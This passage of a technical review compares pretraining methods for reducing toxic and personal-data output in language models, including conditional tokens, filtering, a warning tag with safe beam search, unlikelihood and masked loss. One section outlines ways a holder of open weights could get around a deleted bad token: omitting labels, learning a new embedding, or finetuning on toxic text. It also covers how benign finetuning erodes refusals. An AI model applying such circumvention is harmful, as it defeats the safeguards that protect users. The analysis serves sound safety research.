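Conditional models were slightly more accurate than MLE models on LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction, in both natural-language tasks. On GLUE they came close to MLE models, but how they compared with filtering differed between the two tasks.

| GLUE score | MLE | Conditional | Filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity models: average | 72.1 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
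| – judging grammar | 33.8 | 33.4 | 29.9 |
| – mean of the other seven tasks | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Personal-data models: average | 72.1 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| – judging grammar | 32.0 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| – mean of the other seven tasks | 77.9 | 77.9 | 76.7 |

Among the toxicity models, conditional training's lead over filtering on GLUE comes entirely from the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. On the other seven tasks, the two methods tie on average, and filtering is ahead on five. Among the personal-data models, conditional training beats filtering on all eight tasks, which is much better evidence that the model benefits from text it will not imitate. Both differences are small. The averages vary by 0.5 to 0.9 points across repeated finetuning runs, and this does not include variation between pretraining runs.

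Korbak and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that conditional training separates what a model learns to represent from what it generates. The GLUE scores are consistent with this interpretation, but they do not set conditional training apart, because two other alternatives scored slightly higher on personal data.

Conditional training's weakest results are on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where it fell short of MLE, while filtering and both reward-weighted methods matched or beat MLE. The way the experimenters ran the test may explain part of the deficit. They supplied one good token at the start and then blocked both control tokens, although the models had learned from code with a label before almost every line. When sampling code to measure its style, they had allowed the good token before each line. The paper doesn't report a HumanEval run with this setup, which would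 have shown whether the missing labels made a difference.

Conditional training also reduced the variety of words across samples, as expected of a model that imitates the safest few per cent of the web. Within a single sample, the proportion of distinct words stayed closer to that of MLE, so the models did not become repetitive. Filtering showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Korbak and colleagues saw no severe loss of variety with any method.

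### The bad token

One objection to conditional training is that it also teaches the model to write bad text on request. The model trains on bad segments at full weight, and a single token prompts it to write more like them. When a reader of the forum post asked what the models wrote after the bad token, Korbak and colleagues replied that the models tended to produce toxic text, but not always, because the strict threshold had also labelled many harmless sentences as bad.

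The threshold limits how toxic the model's output can be after the bad token. If 95% of sentences have the bad label, their average toxicity can be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times that of the whole corpus. After the bad token, a model that matched its training data would therefore behave much like an ordinary MLE model. A looser threshold, which labels fewer sentences as bad, would make this output more toxic. In the table above, where nearly nine sentences in ten get the good label, 16.2% of the text with the bad label is toxic, eight times the rate in the corpus. So a developer who labels only clearly toxic sentences as bad keeps more variety in the model's output after the good token, but also makes the bad token produce toxic text more reliably.

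The reader who raised the question proposed deleting the bad token from the vocabulary and the model's parameters just before release, so that anyone who wanted the bad mode would have to rediscover the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The person who replied agreed and suggested also blocking the corresponding direction in the model's internal activations. The discussion includes no test of either measure. Another suggestion was to replace half of the bad text with random noise during training, so that the bad mode would be useless. A second commenter expected this to harm the good mode too, since the point of keeping bad text is for the model to learn from it.

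How much deletion would achieve depends on who controls the model. If users can reach it only through the developer's own service, the developer inserts the good token and blocks the bad one, and users have no way to change either. Deleting the token then adds little. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these precautions, and deletion leaves at least three ways around it:

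- The user can simply leave out the good token. The model has learned from the unlabelled 1% of sentences to write ordinary web text, and under a strict threshold this is nearly as toxic as the text with the bad label.
- The user can add a new token and adjust its embedding until the model produces toxic text. In a model the size of gpt2-small the embedding has only 768 numbers, and the rest of the model can stay as it is.
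- The user can finetune the whole model on a small amount of toxic text, which it already knows how to write.

Nobody in the discussion tried these attacks, so their difficulty is unknown. They would all exploit what the model learned from the bad segments, which its parameters still contain. Filtering avoids this problem for any text the scorer catches, because the model never learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering on these grounds, as a safeguard that resists tampering in models with public weights. The stricter of its two filters removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the filtered models needed only slightly more than one pass over their data to match the baseline's 550 billion tokens. With a filter that narrow, a developer loses little of the text that conditional training is meant to preserve. A developer who plans to publish a model could also combine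 the two methods, deleting the small amount of text that would be dangerous no matter who used it and labelling the much larger amount that is merely unpleasant.

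## Labels in later and larger models

In May 2023, three months after Korbak and colleagues published their comparison, Google released PaLM 2, a large language model also trained partly on labelled text. Google identified toxic text with its Perspective API and labelled it with control tokens, but disclosed neither the threshold nor the length of text it scored at a time. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also reviews how other developers prepared theirs, concludes that Google published too little for anyone to reproduce the work. The tokens take effect when the model generates text, according to Synced (2023), a technology news site. Google lists "built-in control over toxic generation" among PaLM 2's capabilities.

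The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes from PaLM 2 that conditional training also works in larger models, and that labelling only a fraction of the documents was enough to reduce toxicity drastically. Korbak and colleagues had labelled 99% of their sentences. The survey does not give the fraction labelled for PaLM 2, but a better-documented experiment from the same year supports the same conclusion.

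### Toxicity labels in ordinary English

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote labels in plain words instead of special tokens. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API. Their main method, INST, placed a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." before 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and a matching toxic sentence before 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. About 35% of all samples received a label. A variant, MEDA, used "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" instead.

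They trained models of up to 8.3 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, about 90 times the amount in the Korbak comparison. They then had each model continue roughly 100,000 opening fragments 25 times each, and counted how often at least one continuation of a fragment was toxic.

| Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
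| Standard training | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtering | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| INST, no label at generation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| INST, non-toxic label at generation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Most of the benefit depends on supplying the label when generating text. INST labelled nearly all the toxic samples, so only about 0.6% of the unlabelled ones were toxic, compared with 4.14% of the whole corpus. A model that matched its training data perfectly should therefore be much less toxic than the baseline even without a label. The actual reductions without a label were much smaller, but larger models came closer, with a reduction of 5% in the smallest model and 13% in the largest.

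The comparison with filtering is fairer than the one in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. The filter and the labels worked on the same 2,000-token samples, and the researchers replaced every discarded sample with a non-toxic one, so the filtered model did not have to repeat a smaller corpus. But the cutoffs differed, because the filter removed only the worst 4% of samples, while the non-toxic label marked samples from the cleanest third. When the researchers tightened the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.35, the chance of a toxic continuation in a small model fell from 0.29 to 0.25 and then 0.23, compared with 0.15 for INST. They stopped there because clean replacements would have been hard to find, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 might have done as well as the label.

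Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried labelling only 11% of the cleanest samples, leaving more than nine in ten samples in the corpus unlabelled. With the non-toxic label at generation, the 1.3-billion-parameter model then reached 0.18 instead of 0.14, and the smallest model 0.25 instead of 0.14. The larger model kept most of the benefit with far fewer labels, which fits the account of PaLM 2. More detailed labels did not help. When MEDA gave each sample its exact score to two decimal places, toxicity fell by only 7%, possibly because each score appeared too rarely for the model to learn its meaning.

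Accuracy on general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the baseline. The researchers had expected filtering to make models worse at recognizing offensive text, and tested this by giving the models a few examples in the prompt. The small models scored around 50, the score for guessing, so their results are not very informative. At 8.3 billion parameters, the baseline scored 54.7, the filtered model 61.0 and the INST model 61.7. Filtering with replacement did no visible harm, and training on labelled toxic text gave almost no advantage over it.

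Labels can reduce toxicity even if they don't come from a toxicity scorer. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models on documents labelled with information about their source, much like CTRL's source codes. It repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity measurement and found that supplying Wikipedia's web address at generation lowered the average toxicity score. The address also lowered the score of a standard model trained without such labels, but by less. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus, under 1% of Wikipedia samples were toxic, so the address works as a rough "good" label.

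### Safety Pretraining and its warning tag

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a label with several changes to the training text, in models of 1.7 billion parameters. They wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and keeps refusing after further training, whereas Korbak and colleagues wanted a model that seldom writes undesirable text.

The researchers scored web text from 0 (suitable for everyone) to 5 (for example, hate speech or instructions for a crime), using the higher of two classifiers' ratings. The scale is strict at the lower end, where mild swearing scores 1 and a brief mention of political or religious beliefs can score 2. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, then rewrote unsafe passages as lessons, podcast scripts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920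 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers also turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education.

The label is a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. The researchers inserted it at random positions in unsafe text only, with the number of labels equal to 5% of the text's length in tokens, so a 400-token passage received 20 labels. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success.

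Because the positions are random, a model can learn how often the tag appears but not where. A model that matched the data would give the tag a probability of about 5% at any point in a clearly unsafe passage and zero in a clearly safe one. If the text so far were equally likely to be either, the probability would be about 2.5%. The tag's probability therefore serves as a built-in classifier of the text so far.

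Maini and colleagues use this classifier during generation, in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial continuations, extends each with several likely tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Before that final selection, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the tag would come next after each extended candidate, and discards the half of the candidates for which this is highest.

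Suppose that the search keeps two candidates and that "Goodbye, my dear" has four possible continuations:

| Continuation | Probability | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.50 | 0.1% | kept |
| idiot | 0.30 | 4% | discarded |
| fool | 0.15 | 2% | discarded |
| sister | 0.05 | 0.1% | kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "friend" and "idiot". The safe version keeps "sister" instead of "idiot", although "sister" is only a sixth as probable. Because the rule is relative, the search discards half of the candidates and keeps the rest, even when all are harmless or all are harmful. It can steer the model only if some candidates are safe. It also needs an extra calculation for every candidate, or 40 per step with four partial continuations and ten possible tokens for each.

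### How the tag differs from a good or bad prefix

In conditional training, the developer supplies the good token and the model generates text conditioned on it. With the warning tag, the model generates text first, and the search then uses the probability that the tag follows that text.

When nobody supplies a label, a conditional model trained with a good token goes back to writing ordinary web text. In Safety Pretraining, the untagged text was safe, so a model given no tag should continue the way safe text does. Someone who runs the published weights can switch off the search, but the model keeps this default. They could also insert the tag into a prompt, which might work much like the bad token.

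The tag's probability can also rise halfway through an answer that starts harmlessly and then turns dangerous, whereas the developer supplies a prefix before the first word.

The signal could weaken in long answers, however. The search tends to keep tags out of the output, but unsafe text in training almost never went long without one. At a tag rate of 5%, a 100-token stretch of unsafe text would have no tag only about 0.6% of the time. A model that had learned this pattern well would lower the tag's probability as the untagged text grew longer, even if the wording stayed harmful. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the model relies on the wording.

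### Results after harmless finetuning

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Maini and colleagues took the requests from four public benchmarks and used a classifier to judge the answers. Before finetuning, the models could only continue text, so the researchers tested them on harmful requests rewritten as unfinished passages. The standard model completed 44% of these passages harmfully, and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

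All the models then received instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, using data that included examples of refusals. This reduced attack success to similarly low levels in every model. The researchers next finetuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Benign finetuning like this is known to weaken refusals, and afterwards attack success differed clearly between the models.

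| Pretraining text | Attack success after benign finetuning |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tag added | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model five points worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. Another possible reason is that their strict scale also removed much harmless text on sensitive subjects, including politics and religion.

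They describe moral education as bringing the largest gain, but it lowered attack success by 5.1 points, whereas rewriting lowered it by 10.2 points from the safest subset's rate and refusals lowered it by 8.5. The order of the additions may have affected these figures, because each new kind of text had less left to improve. The refusal dialogues also resemble the test, since they show a speaker declining a harmful request, which is what scores well on the benchmarks. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about how models learn from undesirable text in general.

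### How much of the last step comes from the tag

The fall from 20% to about 8% is the largest single step, but Maini and colleagues do not separate the tag's effect from the search's in their written results. They do report that safety-pretrained models had much lower attack success than the standard model both with and without Safe Beam Search, so the search cannot account for the whole improvement over raw web text. But the models without the search also had the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education, so this comparison does not show the effect of the tag alone.

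In this step, the researchers also added tags to some of the safety examples used to instruction-tune the models with tagged pretraining, covering 10% of one dataset's completions. Tagging requires unsafe text to tag, so the step probably also restored some original passages that the earlier steps had left out of the training mixture.

A decisive test would run the tagged model with ordinary decoding and change nothing else. If attack success stayed near 8%, the tag would have changed the model's default behavior. If it rose back toward 20%, the tag would be useful mainly as a signal for the search. The difference matters most for models with public weights, because users can skip the search.

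Maini and colleagues also tested adding the tag only during instruction tuning, to a model with standard pretraining. Attack success after benign finetuning was about 30%, and they conclude that the tag has to be present from pretraining. Comparing this figure with the 8% for tagged pretraining exaggerates the difference if "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it appears to. That model would then have lacked the other additions, which had already lowered attack success to 20% without any tag. The tag lowered attack success by roughly a quarter when added in finetuning (from 38.8% to about 30%) and by roughly 60% when added in pretraining (from 20% to about 8%). The reduction in pretraining is still larger, but in percentage points it is 12 against 9. A later study, covered under "Learning from the start or correcting afterwards", examines when to introduce such data.

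The changes to the text had little effect on general ability. The average score over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for raw text and 42.9% with all the additions except the tag. The comparison has no entry for the tag. A loss of ability would have been hard to see on some of these benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, every model scored between 27% and 29%. GSM8K accuracy was always low, but it fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

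Maini and colleagues found no increase in unnecessary refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

### Labels for quality instead of harm

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used labels at a larger scale, but their aim was to make models more capable. The team included Prabhumoye, who led the earlier NVIDIA experiment. They had a language model with 30 billion parameters rate each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and give it an overall score. They then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before the document. In another version, they used a critique of one or two sentences instead. When generating text, they supplied a label, or a critique describing high-quality work.

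They first trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on roughly 100 billion tokens, labelling only the mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for the same model without labels. On GSM8K, labels raised the score from 35.8 to 50.2. Separately, they continued training an existing 7.5-billion-parameter model and labelled about 15% of the data. Labels raised its average from 46.8 to 53.1, almost exactly the same as when they labelled everything. With critiques the average reached 55.7, though the standard model also improved to 49.6 when given critiques at generation.

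Cui and colleagues also tested labels late in training. They took a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion or 18 trillion tokens and continued training it on specialized mathematics or code, with and without labels.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| – continued without labels | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
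| – continued with labels | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| After 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| – continued without labels | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| – continued with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Training with labels beat standard training in seven of the eight comparisons. At 18 trillion tokens, however, continued training lowered the original model's scores on both mathematics tests, and labels only made the drop smaller. The clearest improvement is on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where the labelled models scored more than ten points higher than those given standard training from either starting point.

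Cui and colleagues estimate that labels can reduce the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of up to 2.8, including the computation used to rate the documents. They gave the baseline the same choice of labels at test time, so the improvement does not come from the prompt alone. After continued training, the labelled 7.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the baseline when it received no label. Prabhumoye and colleagues found a similar pattern for toxicity. In both cases, labels seem mainly to help the model select better text from what it has learned, with less effect on what it writes by default.

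*Introspective X Training* tests only capability, in mathematics, programming, knowledge, reading and, after finetuning, instruction following. It does not test toxicity, privacy or responses to harmful requests. None of the five ratings concerns harm, so a clear, accurate and concise guide to committing fraud could earn a high label. The "high" label might still reduce insults, since polished educational writing contains few of them, but Cui and colleagues did not test this.

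## Unlikelihood and masked loss: penalizing flagged text or declining to learn it

Conditional training teaches a model to write undesirable text and relies on a label to keep that text out of its output. Unlikelihood training and masked loss also leave undesirable text in the training documents, but they never reward the model for predicting it. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in flagged text. Masked loss gives no training signal on those tokens and uses them only as context for the text that follows.

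### The penalty and its gradient

Korbak and colleagues write the unlikelihood objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\ \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log\left(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j})\right)$$

The first sum is MLE on the acceptable segments. The second covers the tokens in flagged segments, where 1 − π is the total probability of all other tokens at that position. This total is highest when the model gives the flagged token a probability of zero. The coefficient α sets the weight of the penalty.

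If the flagged token has probability p and another token k has probability p_k, raising the flagged token's logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising token k's logit changes p at the rate −p·p_k. The derivative of log(1 − p) with respect to p is −1/(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 − p) is therefore −p on the flagged token's logit and p·p_k/(1 − p) on the logit of every other token k. In the earlier example, where the text continues "Goodbye, my dear" with "idiot", the gradients on the three logits are as follows.

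| Treatment of the flagged token | friend (0.6) | fool (0.3) | idiot (0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Masked loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1 | +0.067 | +0.033 | −0.1 |
| Minimizing log p | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

The penalty raises the logit of "fool" as well as that of "friend", because nobody flagged "fool". Changing the logits by these amounts would make the probabilities about 0.616 for "friend", 0.298 for "fool" and 0.087 for "idiot". The logit of "friend" rises more, so "friend" gains all the probability that "idiot" loses, and "fool" falls slightly. "Friend" gains only because the model already preferred it. If the model had given "fool" 0.6 and "friend" 0.3, "fool" would have gained instead. Unlikelihood discourages one token without specifying a replacement, which is usually whatever the model already found likely.

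The last row of the table is MLE with the sign reversed, which minimizes log p. It pushes a word's logit down harder as the word becomes rarer, and it never stops, because log p has no lower limit. When "idiot" has fallen to a probability of 0.001, the gradient on its logit is still −0.999, compared with only −0.001 for unlikelihood. Unlikelihood training therefore barely changes the logit once the word is rare, which makes it much more stable.

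The drawback is that the penalty is strongest on the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and in most flagged sentences these are ordinary words. The scorer flags the whole sentence, so "dear" is penalized too. If the model gave "dear" a probability of 0.7 after "Goodbye, my", the gradient on its logit is −0.7, seven times as large as the gradient for "idiot".

### A method designed against repetition

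*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced the penalty to stop language models from repeating themselves. A model that always picks the most likely next word tends to get stuck in a loop. Given the start of a sentence about the languages in a song, the paper's baseline model alternated between Spanish and Italian, then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. Across its continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

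Welleck and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. At every position, they penalized words that had already appeared in the text, except the true next word, which kept its usual likelihood term. Repeats fell to 28.3%, and perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. The researchers then had the model write continuations and penalized the repeats in them. After 1,500 more updates, about half with this penalty and half with the original objective, repeats fell to 5.8%. Crowdworkers preferred this model's text to the baseline's in 82% of comparisons.

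Korbak and colleagues applied the same penalty to the true next token in flagged text, where it replaces the likelihood term instead of adding to it. A flagged sentence therefore only trains the model on which words to avoid, whereas Welleck and colleagues' model also learned which word to write at each position.

Repetition is also the error this gradient corrects best. A model in a loop may give the next repeat a probability of 0.95, so the gradient lowering that probability is close to its maximum. An insult with probability 0.1 receives about a tenth of that, and one digit of a particular phone number would usually receive even less.

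### Results on unprompted text and benchmarks

Among Korbak and colleagues' five alternatives to MLE, unlikelihood varied most from task to task.

| Task | Threshold on the scorer's output | Penalty weight α | Misalignment score | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.00078 | 1 | large reduction | LAMBADA accuracy very low; GLUE 68.8 (MLE 72.1) |
| Personal data | 0 | 1 | slight reduction | LAMBADA equal to MLE; GLUE 72.9 (MLE 72.1) |
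| Python style | 0 | 0.01 | slight reduction | lowest HumanEval scores of all methods |

The toxicity model lost much more on GLUE than the filtered or conditional model did. Its drop was especially large in recognizing the sentiment of film reviews, where it scored 81.9, compared with 89.0 for the MLE model and 79.9 for a model with no pretraining. The penalty therefore removed more than three quarters of the gain from pretraining on this task, probably by interfering with what the model had learned about hostile words. A shortage of hostile language cannot be the main reason, because the filtered model saw even less of it and still scored 87.2.

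On personal data, by contrast, unlikelihood had the highest GLUE average of the six objectives. Its lead over MLE is about as large as the variation between finetuning runs, so it shows only that the penalty didn't hurt GLUE performance there.

The unlikelihood models used a similar variety of words across samples to MLE models, but repeated words slightly more within a single sample. This is odd because the unlikelihood penalty was invented to prevent repetition, though Korbak and colleagues used it for other purposes.

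### False positives under a penalty

The settings in the table differ so much that they might explain the results by themselves. A simplified case shows how.

Suppose the vocabulary splits "avocado" into "avoc" and "ado", and "avoc" is always followed by "ado". The scorer flags a share f of the sentences containing the word, for reasons that the preceding text does not reveal. If p is the probability the model gives to "ado" after "avoc", and α is the weight on the unlikelihood term, the average objective at this position is (1 − f) log p + αf log(1 − p). This is highest when p = (1 − f)/(1 − f + αf), although the correct probability is 100%.

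| Share of sentences flagged | Masked loss | Unlikelihood, α = 0.01 | Unlikelihood, α = 1 | Minimizing log p, equal weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 99.9% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 99.3% | 60% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 97.1% | 25% | 0% |
| 95% | 100% | 84.0% | 5% | 0% |

With α = 1, each false positive cancels part of what the model learns from acceptable text. If the scorer flags three quarters of the sentences, the model has only a 25% chance of finishing a word correctly, even when only one ending is possible. If the penalty minimizes log p instead, the two terms combine into (1 − 2f) log p, where f is the fraction of sentences flagged. This penalty does no damage while f is below one half, but drives the probability toward zero once f is above one half.

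The threshold for toxicity was strict enough to cause this problem. Korbak and colleagues do not report how many sentences failed it. But the filter applied the same threshold to document averages, and if it kept only a quarter of the toxicity documents, a large share of sentences probably failed too. That share must be smaller than the roughly 95% that conditional training labelled bad, because conditional training used an even stricter threshold.

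Differences in score this small are also hard to detect from a sentence's wording. If an insult comes early in a sentence, a model can learn to apply the penalty only to what follows. It cannot do this when the flag depends on whether a harmless sentence scores 0.0007 or 0.0009, so the penalty spreads to ordinary language, which would explain the very low accuracy on LAMBADA. Conditional training used a similar threshold without this damage because the control token indicates how each sentence scored.

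Some of the fall in toxicity may therefore come from the damage to the model's English, because a model that writes poorly will also write fewer recognizable insults.

The penalty weight α was 1 for both toxicity and personal data, so it cannot explain the difference between them. On personal data, one detected item was enough to flag a sentence. Sentences without names or numbers were not penalized, so the model kept most of its ordinary English. Read literally, the formula would flag every sentence at a threshold of zero, because the reward is never above zero, but the benchmark scores suggest that the experimenters counted clean sentences as acceptable.

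The small effect on the misalignment score probably comes from weak gradients, since any particular surname or digit tends to be improbable. When "Smith" becomes less likely, some of the probability can go to "Jones", which Scrubadub would also count. Insults draw on a smaller vocabulary in which the same few words recur, so repeated penalties can suppress them more effectively.

For Python, the penalty was so weak that the method was close to masked loss, which fits the slight reduction in style violations. The low HumanEval scores are harder to explain, but they may be due to small errors compounding over a program. A model that gives each of 100 forced tokens a probability of 99.3%, as in the second row, would get all of them right only about half the time, unless the sampling method removes the unlikely alternatives.

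Another possible reason is that the model had less to learn from. A line with a missing space around an operator provided almost no useful training signal, even about what the line does. Filtering also discarded such text, but it filled the token budget by repeating the remaining files several times. The unlikelihood model used part of the same budget on lines from which it learned almost nothing.

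Korbak and colleagues published the effect of changing the threshold for filtering and conditional training, but not for unlikelihood. They chose unlikelihood's settings by misalignment score and divergence, without considering LAMBADA or HumanEval. A looser threshold for toxicity might have kept most of the benefit with much less loss of capability. Against adversarial prompts, unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data.

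### Masked loss

If false positives make a penalty expensive, an obvious alternative is to drop the second sum. Writing l_i = 1 for a flagged token and l_i = 0 for any other, masked loss maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x) = \sum_{i:\, l_i = 0} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The sum leaves out the flagged tokens, but the context x_{<i} still includes them. This is the main difference from filtering, which removes the flagged text altogether.

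Suppose the sentence after "Goodbye, my dear idiot" is "She slammed the door." A sentence filter would delete the insult and leave the slammed door unexplained, and a document filter would delete both sentences. Masked loss keeps the insult in the context and trains the model to predict the second sentence. The model can predict "slammed" better if it represents the first sentence as an insult rather than a fond farewell. The gradient from "slammed" passes back through the attention mechanism, which lets the model use earlier tokens, and adjusts how the model processes "idiot". The model therefore learns something about what the word means without being trained to write it.

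As with filtering, acceptable sentences that continue the same opening with "friend" can still lower the probability of "idiot". If "idiot" appears only in flagged sentences, a model that fits the data perfectly will give it zero probability here. False positives don't have this effect on ordinary words, as the table for "avocado" shows. Wrongly flagging a sentence wastes some training text but doesn't teach the model anything false.

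Masked loss never corrects the model. If the scorer misses some insults, the model learns them at full weight, and the flagged text does nothing to counteract this. Some contexts, such as the middle of a long string of abuse, occur almost entirely in flagged text, so the model gets little or no direct training on what should come next. Its output there depends on how it generalizes from other contexts. Unlikelihood at least lowers the probability of the words that followed in the data.

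### Recognizing toxic text without writing it

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in a larger model. Their general method, SLUNG ("selective loss to understand but not generate"), trains on low-risk tokens in the standard way and applies either a masked loss or an unlikelihood penalty to high-risk tokens.

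The researchers used OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training corpus. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining from a saved checkpoint, replacing about 5% of those tokens with Reddit documents that the original filter had rejected. A classifier scored each sentence in the Reddit documents.

| Reddit sentences | Tokens | Masked loss | Unlikelihood |
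| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not toxic (score below 0.0001) | 97 million | standard training | standard training |
| Possibly toxic | 81 million | masked | standard training |
| Definitely toxic (score above 0.99) | 34 million | masked | penalized |

The researchers penalized only definitely toxic sentences because penalizing possibly toxic ones as well had slightly degraded the model. They attribute the degradation to false positives. As a result, the unlikelihood model trained normally on 81 million tokens that the masked-loss model never learned to predict, so the comparison between the two is uneven.

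Wang and colleagues measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations with Google's Perspective API. They measured recognition by training a linear classifier on the model's internal activations and testing how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

The original OLMo model wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at recognizing toxic text. Standard training on all the Reddit text made the model better at recognition but much more toxic. Both SLUNG versions recognized toxic text better than the standard-trained model and wrote far less of it. Training only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. This is a useful comparison because Korbak and colleagues' experiment had no sentence-level filter. All the models improved at recognition after instruction tuning, and the two SLUNG versions still had the best combinations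 of low toxicity and good recognition.

The generation test was fairly easy to pass because the models always chose the most likely next token. A model that gave an insult a probability of 30% would never have written it if something else was more likely. The results show that toxic text did not become the models' default, but they don't show how much of it the models would write under ordinary random sampling.

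The penalty worsened predictions on harmless text from the same source. Perplexity on OLMo's usual corpus stayed at about 10.8 with every method, but it varied more between methods on non-toxic Reddit text that the models had not seen.

| Training | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text |
| --- | --- |
| Original OLMo 1B, no Reddit text added | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic Reddit sentences only | 17.19 |
| All Reddit text, standard training | 17.41 |
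| Masked loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

The unlikelihood model gained a little more than half as much from the Reddit text as the masked model did, although the penalty applied to less than 1% of all its training tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general, including the style of harmless posts. The gradient would have this effect because a toxic sentence on Reddit shares most of its predictable words with the polite sentences around it.

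In smaller runs of 1 billion tokens, the researchers varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text made masked models steadily better at recognition, with only a small increase in toxic output. That increase could come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed. The unlikelihood models were competitive when there was little toxic text, but did not benefit from larger amounts in the same way. Each run used a single random seed, so the trend is more reliable than any one comparison.

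The experiment covered only the last stretch of an existing training run. The model already wrote fluent English and had seen little toxic text, so the results do not show whether masking would work as well from the first token. Wang and colleagues name testing this as the next step. They also object that conditional models can still write harmful text on request, but they did not train one for comparison, so it remains unknown which method produces a model that recognizes toxic text better or writes less of it.

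### Learning about people without naming them

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues finetuned OLMo 1B on biographical answers about invented authors and flagged only the tokens they wanted to suppress, the authors' names. They then asked the model questions that contained the name, and checked whether it repeated a name and whether its answer was right. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
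| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Standard finetuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the names and kept most of the facts. The models avoided names with openings such as "She is best known for". The masked model was not penalized for names, but it learned how to begin an answer only from answers that began with something else, such as a pronoun or a description. It produced names at a rate of 4.1%, which suggests that not training on unwanted text is often enough to suppress it.

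Unlikelihood did much better here than on personal data in the Korbak comparison, although both tasks involved suppressing names. This time the penalty applied only to the names in each sentence. The model also had to avoid only the names of a limited set of invented people, which it saw repeatedly over three passes through the data, while names in web text are practically unlimited. Because the set was limited, the test does not show that a model would avoid names it had never seen flagged.

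Factual accuracy was lower, with six to seven percentage points fewer fully correct answers than under standard finetuning. The difference between masked loss and unlikelihood on this measure was within the variation between runs.

### The same flags with and without a penalty

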